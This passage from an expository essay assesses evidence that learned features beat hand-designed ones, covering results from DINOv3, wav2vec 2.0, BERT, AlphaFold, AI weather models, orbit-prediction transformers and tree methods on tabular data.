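Donahue and colleagues ran the test on several collections:

| Task | What stayed the same | Accuracy with designed features | Accuracy with frozen network features |
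|---|---|---|---|
| Office objects, learned from shop photographs and tested on webcam images | Linear classifier | 11.1% | 52.2% |
| Office objects, learned from camera photographs and tested on webcam images | Linear classifier | 38.8% | 91.5% |
| Bird species | Detector for parts of the bird | 51.0% | 65.0% |
| Caltech-101 objects, 30 training images per category | Only the task | 84.3% | 86.9% |
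| SUN-397 scenes, such as an abbey or a diner | Only the task | 38.0% | 40.9% |

The designed features in the first two rows are SURF, a close relative of SIFT. These rows support premise 2 much better than the ImageNet contest does, because the classifier stayed the same. The last two rows compare the frozen features with the best earlier systems, which combined several kinds of designed features using kernel methods. Here the advantage was less than 3 percentage points. The 41-point gap in the first row overstates what learned features added to the best practice of the time, because a single designed feature with a linear classifier is a weak baseline.

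Layer depth also mattered. On Caltech-101, one type of linear classifier scored 63% with values from the fifth layer and 84% with values from the sixth. This fits the idea that AlexNet's advantage came from its later layers.

According to a footnote in the paper, features from the same network with random weights performed about as well as traditional designed features, so the trained network's advantage over designed features came from training. But the frozen network had been trained on more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs that the competing methods had not used. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of learning features from the benefit of those labels. SIFT has no weights that extra photographs could improve, so in practice the two benefits go together.

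### Image features without labels

AlexNet needed a person to label every training photograph. Self-supervised learning avoids this by setting the network a task whose answers come from the images themselves. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights this way. For each image, their program makes two large and eight small crops. A student network, given one crop, has to match a teacher network's output for a different crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In a second task, the program hides some patches of the image from the student, which has to reproduce the teacher's output for them.

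A linear probe on the frozen DINOv3 network classified 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images correctly with its first guess, compared with about 59% for a single AlexNet. The best comparable network pretrained on images with captions reached 89.3%, and a network with 22 billion weights trained on billions of labelled images reached 89.5% under a slightly different procedure. The probe has about 4.1 million weights (4,096 values times 1,000 categories), less than a thousandth of the number in the frozen network, so the classification relies almost entirely on features the frozen network had already learned.

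That is less clear for tasks that need an answer for every region of an image. Siméoni and colleagues trained an object detector on top of the frozen network and scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard test of finding and naming objects. The best earlier system they list scored 66.0 after its developers trained all 2 billion of its weights. But the new detector has 100 million weights of its own and was also trained on a second large collection of labelled images, so it could build further features. On ADE20K, which tests assigning every pixel to a category, a linear layer on DINOv3 scored 55.9 and a decoder with 927 million weights scored 63.0. A low score from a linear layer can therefore mean that the information is present but takes more computation to extract.

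A probe's score is also specific to its task. As DINOv3 trained, its ImageNet score kept rising, but its score for assigning pixels to categories began to fall after about 200,000 steps and eventually dropped below its early level. The features for individual patches had become less local, so they resembled the features of unrelated parts of the image.

Siméoni and colleagues corrected the problem with a method they call Gram anchoring. They compute the similarity between every pair of patches in an image, which gives a table X Xᵀ, where each row of X holds the values for one patch. They do the same with an earlier version of the network that still had good patch features, and then penalise the squared difference between the two tables:

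‖X_now X_nowᵀ − X_early X_earlyᵀ‖²

The patch values can still change as long as their similarities to one another stay close to the earlier pattern. Scores on pixel-level tasks improved within 10,000 steps. The features are learned, but people noticed what was wrong with them and specified a property they should have.

People also chose the data, and some of the judgement that once went into designing features now goes into selecting it. Siméoni and colleagues selected 1.7 billion images from about 17 billion public Instagram images. They used an earlier network to balance the subjects, and they added images that resembled those in existing research collections. One training batch in ten consisted only of ImageNet photographs, without their labels. In shorter runs with the same learning method, training on the selected mixture instead of unselected images raised the share of plants and animals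 that the network identified in the iNaturalist 2021 collection from 70.1% to 87.0%.

By 2026, many vision researchers were using pretrained features as an off-the-shelf component. In *Back to the Feature* (2026), the pretrained model DINOv3 is the only learned part of a system that estimates an object's position and orientation. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) uses DINOv3 to find manipulated regions in photographs. It keeps the decoder small so that differences in performance can be attributed to the features and how they were adapted.

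*Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) compared several networks using the same classifier. On average, DINOv3's features beat those of ResNet-50, an older network trained with labels, and larger versions of DINOv3 did better than smaller ones. The study warns against crediting size alone, because the released versions also differ in how much pretraining they had. Like other tests with frozen features, this comparison can show that one network's features are better for a task, but not whether the network's data, architecture or size is responsible.

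*SIGMA* (2026), however, found that large pretrained vision models often do worse at tasks such as object detection if their weights stay frozen. *PoseBench* (2026) still counts ordinary training on labelled categories as a strong baseline for pretraining, so pretraining without labels makes it possible to use more images but does not guarantee better features.

### Speech

Speech recognisers of the 2000s contained more designed stages than image classifiers did. They began by turning the sound into a spectrogram, a record of how much energy there is at each frequency over time. A common version measures the energy in 80 frequency bands, spaced to match human hearing, in windows of 25 milliseconds that start 10 milliseconds apart. A second of audio is usually 16,000 numbers, and the spectrogram reduces it to 100 × 80 = 8,000. Many systems compressed each window further, to about 13 numbers.

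The next stage used a dictionary in which linguists had split words into phones, the basic sounds of speech. A statistical model scored how well each moment of sound matched each part of a phone. Finally, a language model gave higher scores to likely word sequences.

The early success in speech that Bengio, Courville and Vincent cite came from replacing only the scoring step with a deep network. The network still took designed spectral features as input, and the rest of the system still used phones. That result supports a narrower version of premise 2, in which a network improves on designed features by learning more features on top of them.

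*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) replaced both the spectrogram and the phones. Convolutional layers convert the raw sound wave into one list of values every 20 milliseconds. During pretraining, the program hides about half of these lists from a transformer, in stretches that average 0.3 seconds. For each hidden moment, the transformer has to pick the right sound unit from 101 candidates, with the other 100 drawn from elsewhere in the same recording. The network learns the units during the same training. Many of them corresponded to a particular speech sound in recordings that people had labelled phone by phone, although pretraining had used no transcripts or phone labels.

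The researchers then added a linear layer that outputs letters and fine-tuned the network on recordings with transcripts. The smallest set had 48 recordings, totalling ten minutes of speech. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, with the clean test set before the slash and the harder one after it. All the pretrained networks had processed 53,200 hours of speech without transcripts.

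| Transcribed speech | No language model | With a transformer language model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40.2% / 38.7% | 4.8% / 8.2% |
| 1 hour | 17.2% / 20.3% | 2.9% / 5.8% |
| 10 hours | 6.3% / 10.0% | 2.6% / 4.9% |
| 960 hours | 2.2% / 4.5% | 1.8% / 3.3% |
| 960 hours, no pretraining | 3.0% / 7.7% | 2.1% / 4.6% |

The error rate people usually quote for ten minutes of transcripts, 4.8%, depends heavily on the language model, which was trained on a large body of written text. Without it, the system got two words in five wrong. Many of its errors were phonetic spellings, such as "coud" for "could" and "wil" for "will". So pretraining produced good features for speech sounds, and the language model supplied most of the knowledge of English spelling.

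The last two rows show how much pretraining adds when transcripts are plentiful. With the same architecture and transcripts, pretraining lowers the error rate with a language model from 2.1% to 1.8% on clean speech and from 4.6% to 3.3% on harder speech. Most of this gain disappeared when Baevski and colleagues pretrained on only the 960 hours for which they also had transcripts, which gave error rates of 2.0% and 4.1%. Conformer, which they list for comparison, starts from a designed spectrogram and scored 1.9% and 3.9% without pretraining. With enough transcripts, learning from the raw sound wave gives no clear advantage over a spectrogram.

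Another comparison in the paper supports the same conclusion. On TIMIT, a test of recognising individual phones, a network that learned its own frequency filters from raw speech had an error rate of 18.0%. A different network, which used designed features adjusted to each speaker, got 14.9%, and wav2vec 2.0 got 8.3%. Since the network with designed features beat the one that learned its own filters, raw input cannot explain why wav2vec 2.0 did better than both. Pretraining and the transformer are more likely causes.

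All of these results come from fine-tuning, which changed the transformer's weights and left only the convolutional layers frozen. They are therefore weaker evidence about the pretrained features than a linear probe on a frozen network would be. Better performance on the pretraining task also didn't always improve speech recognition. When one variant of the network had to match continuous values instead of discrete units, it picked the right candidate 78% of the time instead of 62%, but its word error after fine-tuning rose from 8.0% to 8.6%. Baevski and colleagues explain that continuous values carry details of the speaker and background noise, which make the matching task easier but don't help in recognising words.

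The clearest support for premise 3 comes from *data2vec* (2022), which applied one self-supervised method to speech, images and text. With ten minutes of transcripts and a simpler language model, it had error rates of 7.9% and 12.3% on the two LibriSpeech tests, compared with 9.1% and 15.6% for a wav2vec 2.0 network pretrained on the same audio. A shared method can therefore learn useful features in all three fields, although this doesn't show that they account for the same share of progress in each. Self-supervised features remain popular where transcripts are scarce. *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025), a study of children's speech, describes wav2vec 2.0 and two similar models as the most widely used of their kind.

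Whisper, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2022, again used a designed spectrogram, with 80 frequency bands. A transformer takes 30-second stretches of it and outputs text directly, with no phones, pronunciation dictionary or separate language model. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. On the clean LibriSpeech test, Whisper and a version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on LibriSpeech both got 2.7% of words wrong. On other English test sets, Whisper made about 55% fewer errors on average. Both systems learn their features, so feature learning alone cannot explain the difference. Whisper was larger and had trained on far more varied transcribed speech.

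In 2026, the accuracy of speech recognition still depends strongly on how close a recording is to the training data. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims of record performance, notes that tests on short English recordings have become saturated. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) introduces a public comparison set up partly for this reason, and concludes that no single model is best for every purpose. By late March 2026, the comparison covered 86 models from 26 organisations.

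*Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (2026) tested speech recognisers on German conversations between doctors and patients. The best current models sometimes had error rates in the low single digits, but Whisper large-v3 made markedly more errors with complex accents. Telephone calls are harder still. In *Responsible ASR* (2026), open models including Whisper large-v3 got at least about 28% of the words wrong in English calls and at least 43% in Hindi ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to training on recordings of people reading aloud into good microphones. Whisper also sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke.

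### Language

The older features for text were mostly counts. To decide whether a film review was positive, a program counted how often each word occurred and learned a weight for each count. To predict the next word, it counted how often short sequences had appeared in a large body of text. LeCun and colleagues point out that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion sequences of three words, and most of them never appear in any training text. Counting also treats every word as unrelated to every other, so what a program learns from examples with "cat" doesn't help it with "kitten". For tasks such as finding names, engineers added features like capital letters, word endings and lists of known places.

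Word vectors represent each word as a list of perhaps 300 learned numbers instead of a separate symbol, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. Bengio, Courville and Vincent describe an early system, SENNA, that shared one set of learned representations across tasks such as labelling parts of speech and finding names. It matched or approached the best specialised systems on these tasks with far fewer hand-designed features.

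The best-known method, word2vec, came from Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google in 2013. It takes pairs of words that occur near each other, mixes in k random pairs for each real one, and trains the vectors to tell real pairs from random ones. A word w has a vector v_w, and a neighbouring word c has a vector u_c. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that if the vectors are long enough, training leads to

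v_w · u_c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k

where P(w, c) is the share of all real pairs that consist of w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each word. Suppose "drink" and "tea" each appear in one pair in 1,000 and occur together in one pair in 100,000. Chance alone would put them together once in a million pairs, so the ratio is 10 and its logarithm is about 2.3. With k = 5, the vectors' product should be about 2.3 − 1.6 = 0.7. Everything on the right-hand side of the formula comes from counting.

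Word vectors are thus a compressed form of the counts they replaced. In early comparisons, the learned vectors still performed much better than the counts. In 2015, Levy, Goldberg and Ido Dagan traced much of this gap to settings that researchers had tuned for the learned vectors but not for the counts, such as how to treat rare words and distant neighbours. With the same settings applied to both, neither approach was better overall, so the evidence that learned features beat counted ones is weak for individual words.

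The evidence is stronger for features that depend on context. A word vector is the same wherever the word appears, so "bank" has one vector for both rivers and money. BERT, a transformer that Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018, represents each word differently depending on the words around it. It learned by predicting hidden words in text. Developers could adapt it to many tasks by adding a small output layer and fine-tuning the whole network.

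Devlin and colleagues also tested BERT with its weights frozen, on the task of finding names in news reports. A small recurrent network given only BERT's context-free word vectors scored 91.0 out of 100. With values from BERT's last four layers, it scored 96.1, and fine-tuning all of BERT gave 96.4. Both frozen versions had the same pretraining, so the 5-point gain came from what the later layers computed from context. However, the small network on top was not linear, and the test did not include counted features.

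From about 2020, larger language models no longer needed even the added output layer for many purposes, because users could describe the task in ordinary words. The leading language models of 2026 translate, summarise, answer questions and write code with a single set of weights and no separate parser or dictionary of word meanings. The tokeniser is usually the only designed stage left. It splits text into common words and word fragments before the network processes it, and its vocabulary normally comes from counting which strings of letters occur often.

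General language models are the widest success of learned features, but they make poor test cases for premise 2. Donahue and colleagues could test AlexNet's features on scenes and bird species outside its training categories. Language models' training text already contains translations, summaries and answered questions, so doing well on these tasks does not necessarily mean that their features transfer to new tasks. Many developers also keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot freeze the network and train a linear layer on its internal values.

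## Proteins, weather and tabular data

Specialists in vision, speech and language designed features because nobody could write down a rule for recognising a dog or a word. But physicists have equations for the forces between atoms and for the motion of air, and forecasters have run programs based on such equations since the 1950s. For predicting protein shapes and weather, the designed alternative to learned features is therefore much stronger than SIFT or a spectrogram. Tabular data, such as patient records and loan applications, are also a hard case for premise 3, but because simpler methods outperformed deep networks on them for years.

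### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Simulating the forces between all its atoms takes too much computation even for proteins of moderate size, so researchers also look for clues in evolution. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes although many of their residues differ. Suppose residue 20 has a positive charge and touches residue 85, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes residue 20 negative, the two repel each other, and the protein is more likely to keep working if residue 85 becomes positive. When biologists line up hundreds of related sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, positions 20 and 85 will then tend to change together, which suggests that they touch.

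Earlier systems calculated a designed statistic for how strongly each pair of positions varied together. A neural network converted these statistics into distances, and a separate program assembled the shape. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a network that learns to go from the alignment to the shape directly. Their system, AlphaFold 2, maintains two tables of learned values. The alignment representation has an entry for every residue of every related sequence. The pair representation has an entry for every pair of residues in the target protein and encodes how the two are related. A stack of 48 blocks updates both tables, and each block exchanges information in three ways:

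1. **From the alignment to the pairs.** For residues i and j, the block multiplies values in column i by values in column j within each sequence and adds up the products. The network can thus learn its own measure of how two positions vary together.
2. **Among the pairs.** The block updates the entry for i and j using the entries for i and k and for j and k, for every third residue k. This reflects a fact of geometry. If i is 5 ångströms from k, and k is 4 ångströms from j, then i and j cannot be more than 9 ångströms apart. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)
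3. **From the pairs back to the alignment.** The pair entries adjust how much attention each residue pays to the others in its sequence.

A final module treats each residue as a rigid body that can move independently. It starts with all the residues at the same point, then moves and rotates them into place using a form of attention that gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated. The system then feeds its output back through the network to refine the shape.

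In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a blind test on protein structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. Its median error for protein backbones was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. On 3,144 newer protein chains without a close match in the training data, its median error was 1.46 Å.

This is good evidence for premise 3, because a learned measure of co-variation replaced a designed one. AlphaFold 2 also forms hydrogen bonds correctly, although nobody gave it a formula for scoring them. But it still relies on much designed knowledge. Conventional search programs build the alignment, and the network's architecture contains the geometry of triangles and rotations. Jumper and colleagues credit this "physical and geometric inductive bias" with helping the network learn efficiently from limited data.

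They also removed parts of the system and found that many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. The triangle step has one version with attention and one without. Either version alone gave high accuracy, and both together gave more. Removing one of two large sequence databases lowered the average CASP14 score by 0.4 or 0.7 points out of 100, depending on the database, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and having more than about 100 adds little. None of these tests replaces learned features with designed ones while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show how much of the lead over other methods came from feature learning.

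AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy. For each residue it outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances between that residue and its neighbours match the true structure. On 10,795 newer chains, the best straight-line fit was

measured accuracy = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so chains with a score of 90 had an average measured accuracy of about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, which leaves room for large errors on individual proteins.

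### Altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, predicts a protein's shape together with the position of a ligand, a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to the protein. Models that do this are called co-folding models. AlphaFold 3 relies less on alignments than its predecessor and has fewer built-in chemical rules. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position in 80.5% of cases on a standard benchmark, and in 93.2% when it was also given the location of the binding pocket. A conventional physics-based program reaches about 60% when given the pocket.

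Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether this accuracy comes from modelling physical forces. They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of its residues touch the ATP. In one test they replaced all eleven with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removes most of the attraction between the protein and the ATP. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulk should fill the binding pocket. In a third they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity. They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, and ran a physical simulation of each altered protein to estimate how likely the ATP was to stay bound.

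| Change to the eleven residues | Chance that ATP is bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All find the correct position, with varying precision |
| Replaced with glycine | 42% | All keep ATP in much the same position |
| Replaced with phenylalanine | 0% | Two leave ATP entirely inside the site; the other two still favour the site |
| Replaced with dissimilar residues | 0% | All keep ATP in the original site |

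The glycine test is weaker evidence because the simulation suggests that ATP would often stay bound despite the change. The predictions for the other two changes are harder to defend, and several had overlapping protein and ligand atoms, which is physically impossible.

Masters and colleagues repeated the alterations with AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein-ligand pairs. Among its more confident predictions, the model placed 78% of ligands correctly before the alterations. Afterwards, it still placed between 42% and 52% of them in the original position, depending on the type of alteration. The alterations changed many predictions, but more than half of the correct placements remained even though the binding site had been disrupted.

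The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged end with a strongly positive one, AlphaFold 3 and another model, Boltz-1, moved the ligand partly out of the pocket. In another test, the researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time. A third model, Chai-1, placed the sugar outside the pocket after the first addition, when the simulation still showed an 81% chance of it being bound. Boltz-1 still placed it near the original site after the last addition, when the chance was zero.

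The models had seen CDK2 with ATP in training, but memorising that pair does not fully explain their errors, because three of the four made the same kind of error on MEK1 and its ligand, a pair outside their training data. Masters and colleagues suggest another cause, which they did not test directly. Changing 11 residues out of about 300 probably leaves the database search results the same, so the models still receive the same alignment and known structures as input. If they are right, the errors come partly from an input stage that people designed, and the learned features had little chance to reflect the change.

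The models still seem to depend heavily on familiar examples. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that their accuracy correlates strongly with similarity to the training data, under every definition of success tested. Natural proteins rarely have a useful binding site destroyed while the rest of the sequence stays intact, so a model can do well on them by learning which kinds of protein bind which ligands and where. A drug designer who wants to know how a mutation or a new chemical group affects binding needs a model that also accounts for the physical forces. Confidence scores may not reveal the problem, since Masters and colleagues found that the models can assign considerable confidence to physically impossible structures.

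### Weather forecasts from data

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations of motion and heat in short time steps, with simplified formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the cells. An AI weather model instead learns to predict the state of the whole atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. Feeding the output back in gives a longer forecast.

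GraphCast, a graph network from Google DeepMind with about 37 million weights, was one of the first machine-learning models to beat the leading physical forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. Its successor, GenCast, uses diffusion to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts showing the range of likely outcomes. Ilan Price and colleagues reported in 2024 that GenCast beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations.

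Forecasting centres now use such models every day. ECMWF added its own AI model to its regular service in February 2025 and an AI ensemble that July. The US agency NOAA began running a model based on GraphCast in December 2025. Both still run their physical models.

Physics also enters the AI models through their data. Most of them learn from ERA5, a record of about 40 years of weather. No set of instruments measures the whole atmosphere, so ECMWF produced the record by combining observations with a physical model that fills in the gaps. The initial state for a daily forecast usually comes from the same kind of process. In weather, learned features have matched or beaten the designed equations at predicting how the atmosphere changes from that state, but the equations still help produce the training data and the initial state.

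*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a program would need about 10³⁰ years of records if it could forecast only by finding a past day that closely matched today across the whole globe. Forty years of records may be enough for a network because it can match weather region by region and generalise from the matches. This resembles the advantage that Bengio, Courville and Vincent claimed for distributed codes, which can represent inputs that never occurred in training by combining familiar parts.

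### Storms and heat outside the training data

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested how far such generalisation goes. They trained several versions of a weather model called FourCastNet, including one on all the data and another on data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather. But the version trained without strong storms could not forecast category 5 storms and typically predicted much weaker ones, even though its training data included many weak cyclones.

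The training data for other versions left out strong storms from only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. These versions still had some skill at predicting category 5 storms in that basin, presumably because they had learned from similar storms in other oceans.

This distinction helps explain conflicting results on record-breaking weather. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physical model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than several leading AI models. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on record-breaking heat over land in every region and at every lead time they tested.

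Wessel and colleagues argue that earlier studies reached a different conclusion because they judged single forecasts. Many AI models that give only one forecast learn by minimising squared error, which pushes them towards the average outcome. If there is an 80% chance of 37°C tomorrow and a 20% chance of 42°C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38°C, which leaves out the possible record of 42°C. In a good ensemble, about one forecast in five would show 42°C. Some apparent failures on extremes therefore come from the training objective and are weak evidence about what the network's features can represent.

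AI models also forecast cyclones better than Sun's experiment alone would suggest. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational ones had a larger relative advantage over ECMWF's physical ensemble near cyclones than they had globally. Some AI models still forecast unusual cyclone behaviour poorly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an early AI model that usually forecasts cyclone tracks better than physical models do, did worse than they did on the rare tracks that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

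A record temperature at one location may resemble temperatures from elsewhere in the model's training data, but Sun and colleagues removed a whole class of storm from the training data for the entire planet. Their experiment is therefore the better guide to how models would handle weather that has never happened anywhere, which a warming climate could produce. The comparisons with real cyclones and heat records better show how current models perform in use.

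### The missing butterfly effect

In physical simulations, tiny disturbances grow very fast in thunderstorms and spread until they have changed the weather everywhere, after about two weeks. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements are. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) checked whether six AI models reproduce it. They ran groups of five forecasts from the same day in June 2021, with starting points that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty.

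In the most detailed physical simulation, the energy of the differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model, showed no such rapid growth. If the atmosphere behaved as these two models do, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. The other four models showed faster early growth, but it looked like noise and was unrelated to rain. In two of them, it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. They concluded that it probably came from rounding errors in the chip's arithmetic.

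Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts. The uncertainty in real measurements is about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in the test, and differences of that size grow at realistic rates in the AI models. The missing effect matters more to scientists studying how predictable the atmosphere is with an AI model. Selz and Craig think the training data are the most likely cause, because models with very different architectures and sizes all failed to reproduce the effect.

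Hassanzadeh and colleagues agree about the data and argue that the missing effect helps explain why AI forecasts are so good. Training data leave out the smallest and fastest processes, so a network learns their typical influence on large weather systems without the rapid error growth they cause in a physical model.

One piece of evidence comes from Pangu-Weather, which exists in versions with different time steps. With a step of 24 hours, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and small disturbances grew slowly. With a step of one hour, disturbances grew much more like they do in a physical model, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is not conclusive by itself, because a shorter step also gives errors more chances to build up. The researchers therefore trained networks on a simple artificial system with large, slow variables and small, fast ones. Networks that learned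 from all the variables at the finest time step reproduced something like the butterfly effect, and their forecasts of the large variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on coarse data. Short steps did not have this effect when the small variables were missing.

The same researchers also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Solving the physical equations in reverse fails quickly, because friction and other processes that normally smooth out differences magnify them instead. But a network reconstructed past weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forecast. A network that had learned the actual laws of motion should not have been able to do this. When predicting large-scale weather from coarse data, a less faithful representation of the physics can be more accurate.

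### Orbits without Newton's law

The atmosphere is too complex for anyone to check easily whether a network has learned its equations. Planetary motion is a simpler case with a known answer. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. His law also applies to falling objects, tides and spacecraft.

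Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error). To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers fine-tuned it on a small number of correct examples to output the force on each planet. A network that already represented the force, or the masses and distances that determine it, should need little further training.

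The predicted forces were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one set the best match was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer relied on many separate rules of thumb.

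A linear probe can find a property that the network does not use. Fine-tuning the network on a few examples and studying its errors shows which patterns it extends to new cases. Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks mostly predicted legal moves, but on new tasks they tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. They had often learned little about the board beyond what the training task required.

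In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to choices made before training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the transformer had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received.

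With 100 past positions, the network came to encode the ellipse. Linear probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two past positions the result was reversed, and the R² for the force was about 0.999. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, since over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

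and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse in any direct way, so the restriction made the force the easier thing to learn.

The network that encoded ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the force-based one, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. As with the weather models, the representation closer to the underlying law gave worse predictions on data like the training data. It should do better on data unlike the training data. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new orbit, the force-based method could predict that orbit from two positions after the collision, while an ellipse fitted to the whole history would be wrong. Liu and colleagues expect force-based networks to generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

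High accuracy on test data is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the law behind the data, since several representations can give nearly the same predictions on that data. This supports part of premise 4. But in this small example, the designer's choice of the number of past positions determined which representation the network learned, so the designer had more influence than the premise allows.

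More data would not always help either. Matthew Colbrook, Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko (2026) studied methods that learn how a system changes over time by looking for features in which its behaviour becomes linear. If a number is squared at every step, for example, its logarithm doubles. They constructed systems designed to defeat any learning algorithm. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, no algorithm can do better than a coin toss on some of these problems, even with infinite data. An algorithm may be unable to tell when it has enough data, or the important patterns may be impossible to separate. These limits apply to learning from data in general, so they are not a particular weakness of deep networks. The researchers also developed a method with guaranteed error bounds, which outperformed leading AI models on 40 years of Arctic sea-ice records while running on a laptop.

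### Why trees beat networks on tables

In a table, each row is an example and each column is a measurement that someone chose to record, such as age or blood pressure. Because the columns are already designed features, a network has less to discover in them than in raw pixels. For many years the best methods for such data used decision trees. A tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests, each on one column, such as whether the patient is over 65. Gradient boosting adds together the predictions of hundreds of small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before.

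Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared trees and deep networks on 45 datasets in *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* (2022). Most of the comparisons used about 10,000 training examples, and each method had the same opportunity to tune its settings. The trees were more accurate and took less time to train. The researchers then altered the data to find out why:

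- **Sharp jumps.** They smoothed the training answers so that nearby rows had similar ones. This hurt the trees but hardly affected the networks, which suggests that the networks had not been learning the sharp jumps in the first place.
- **Useless columns.** Removing uninformative columns narrowed the gap between trees and a standard network, and adding more widened it.
- **Mixed columns.** They rotated the data, replacing the columns with random combinations of all of them. The trees then did worse than the networks.

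The last experiment shows most clearly that the networks could not exploit the separate meanings of columns such as age and blood pressure. A standard network starts with random weights on every column, so it learns about as well from mixed columns as from the original ones. A tree exploits the original columns automatically because it splits on one at a time. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that if rotating the data doesn't affect how well a learner performs, the number of examples it needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

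TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2025, reversed the result for small tables. It is a transformer trained on about 100 million artificial tables. A program made each table by drawing a random network of causes and effects and generating rows from it, then hid some of the answers for the transformer to predict. A user gives the trained model a real table with known answers, along with the rows that need predictions, and the model predicts their answers without changing any weights. Its attention alternates between the columns of a row and the rows of a column, so it treats columns as separate quantities from the start.

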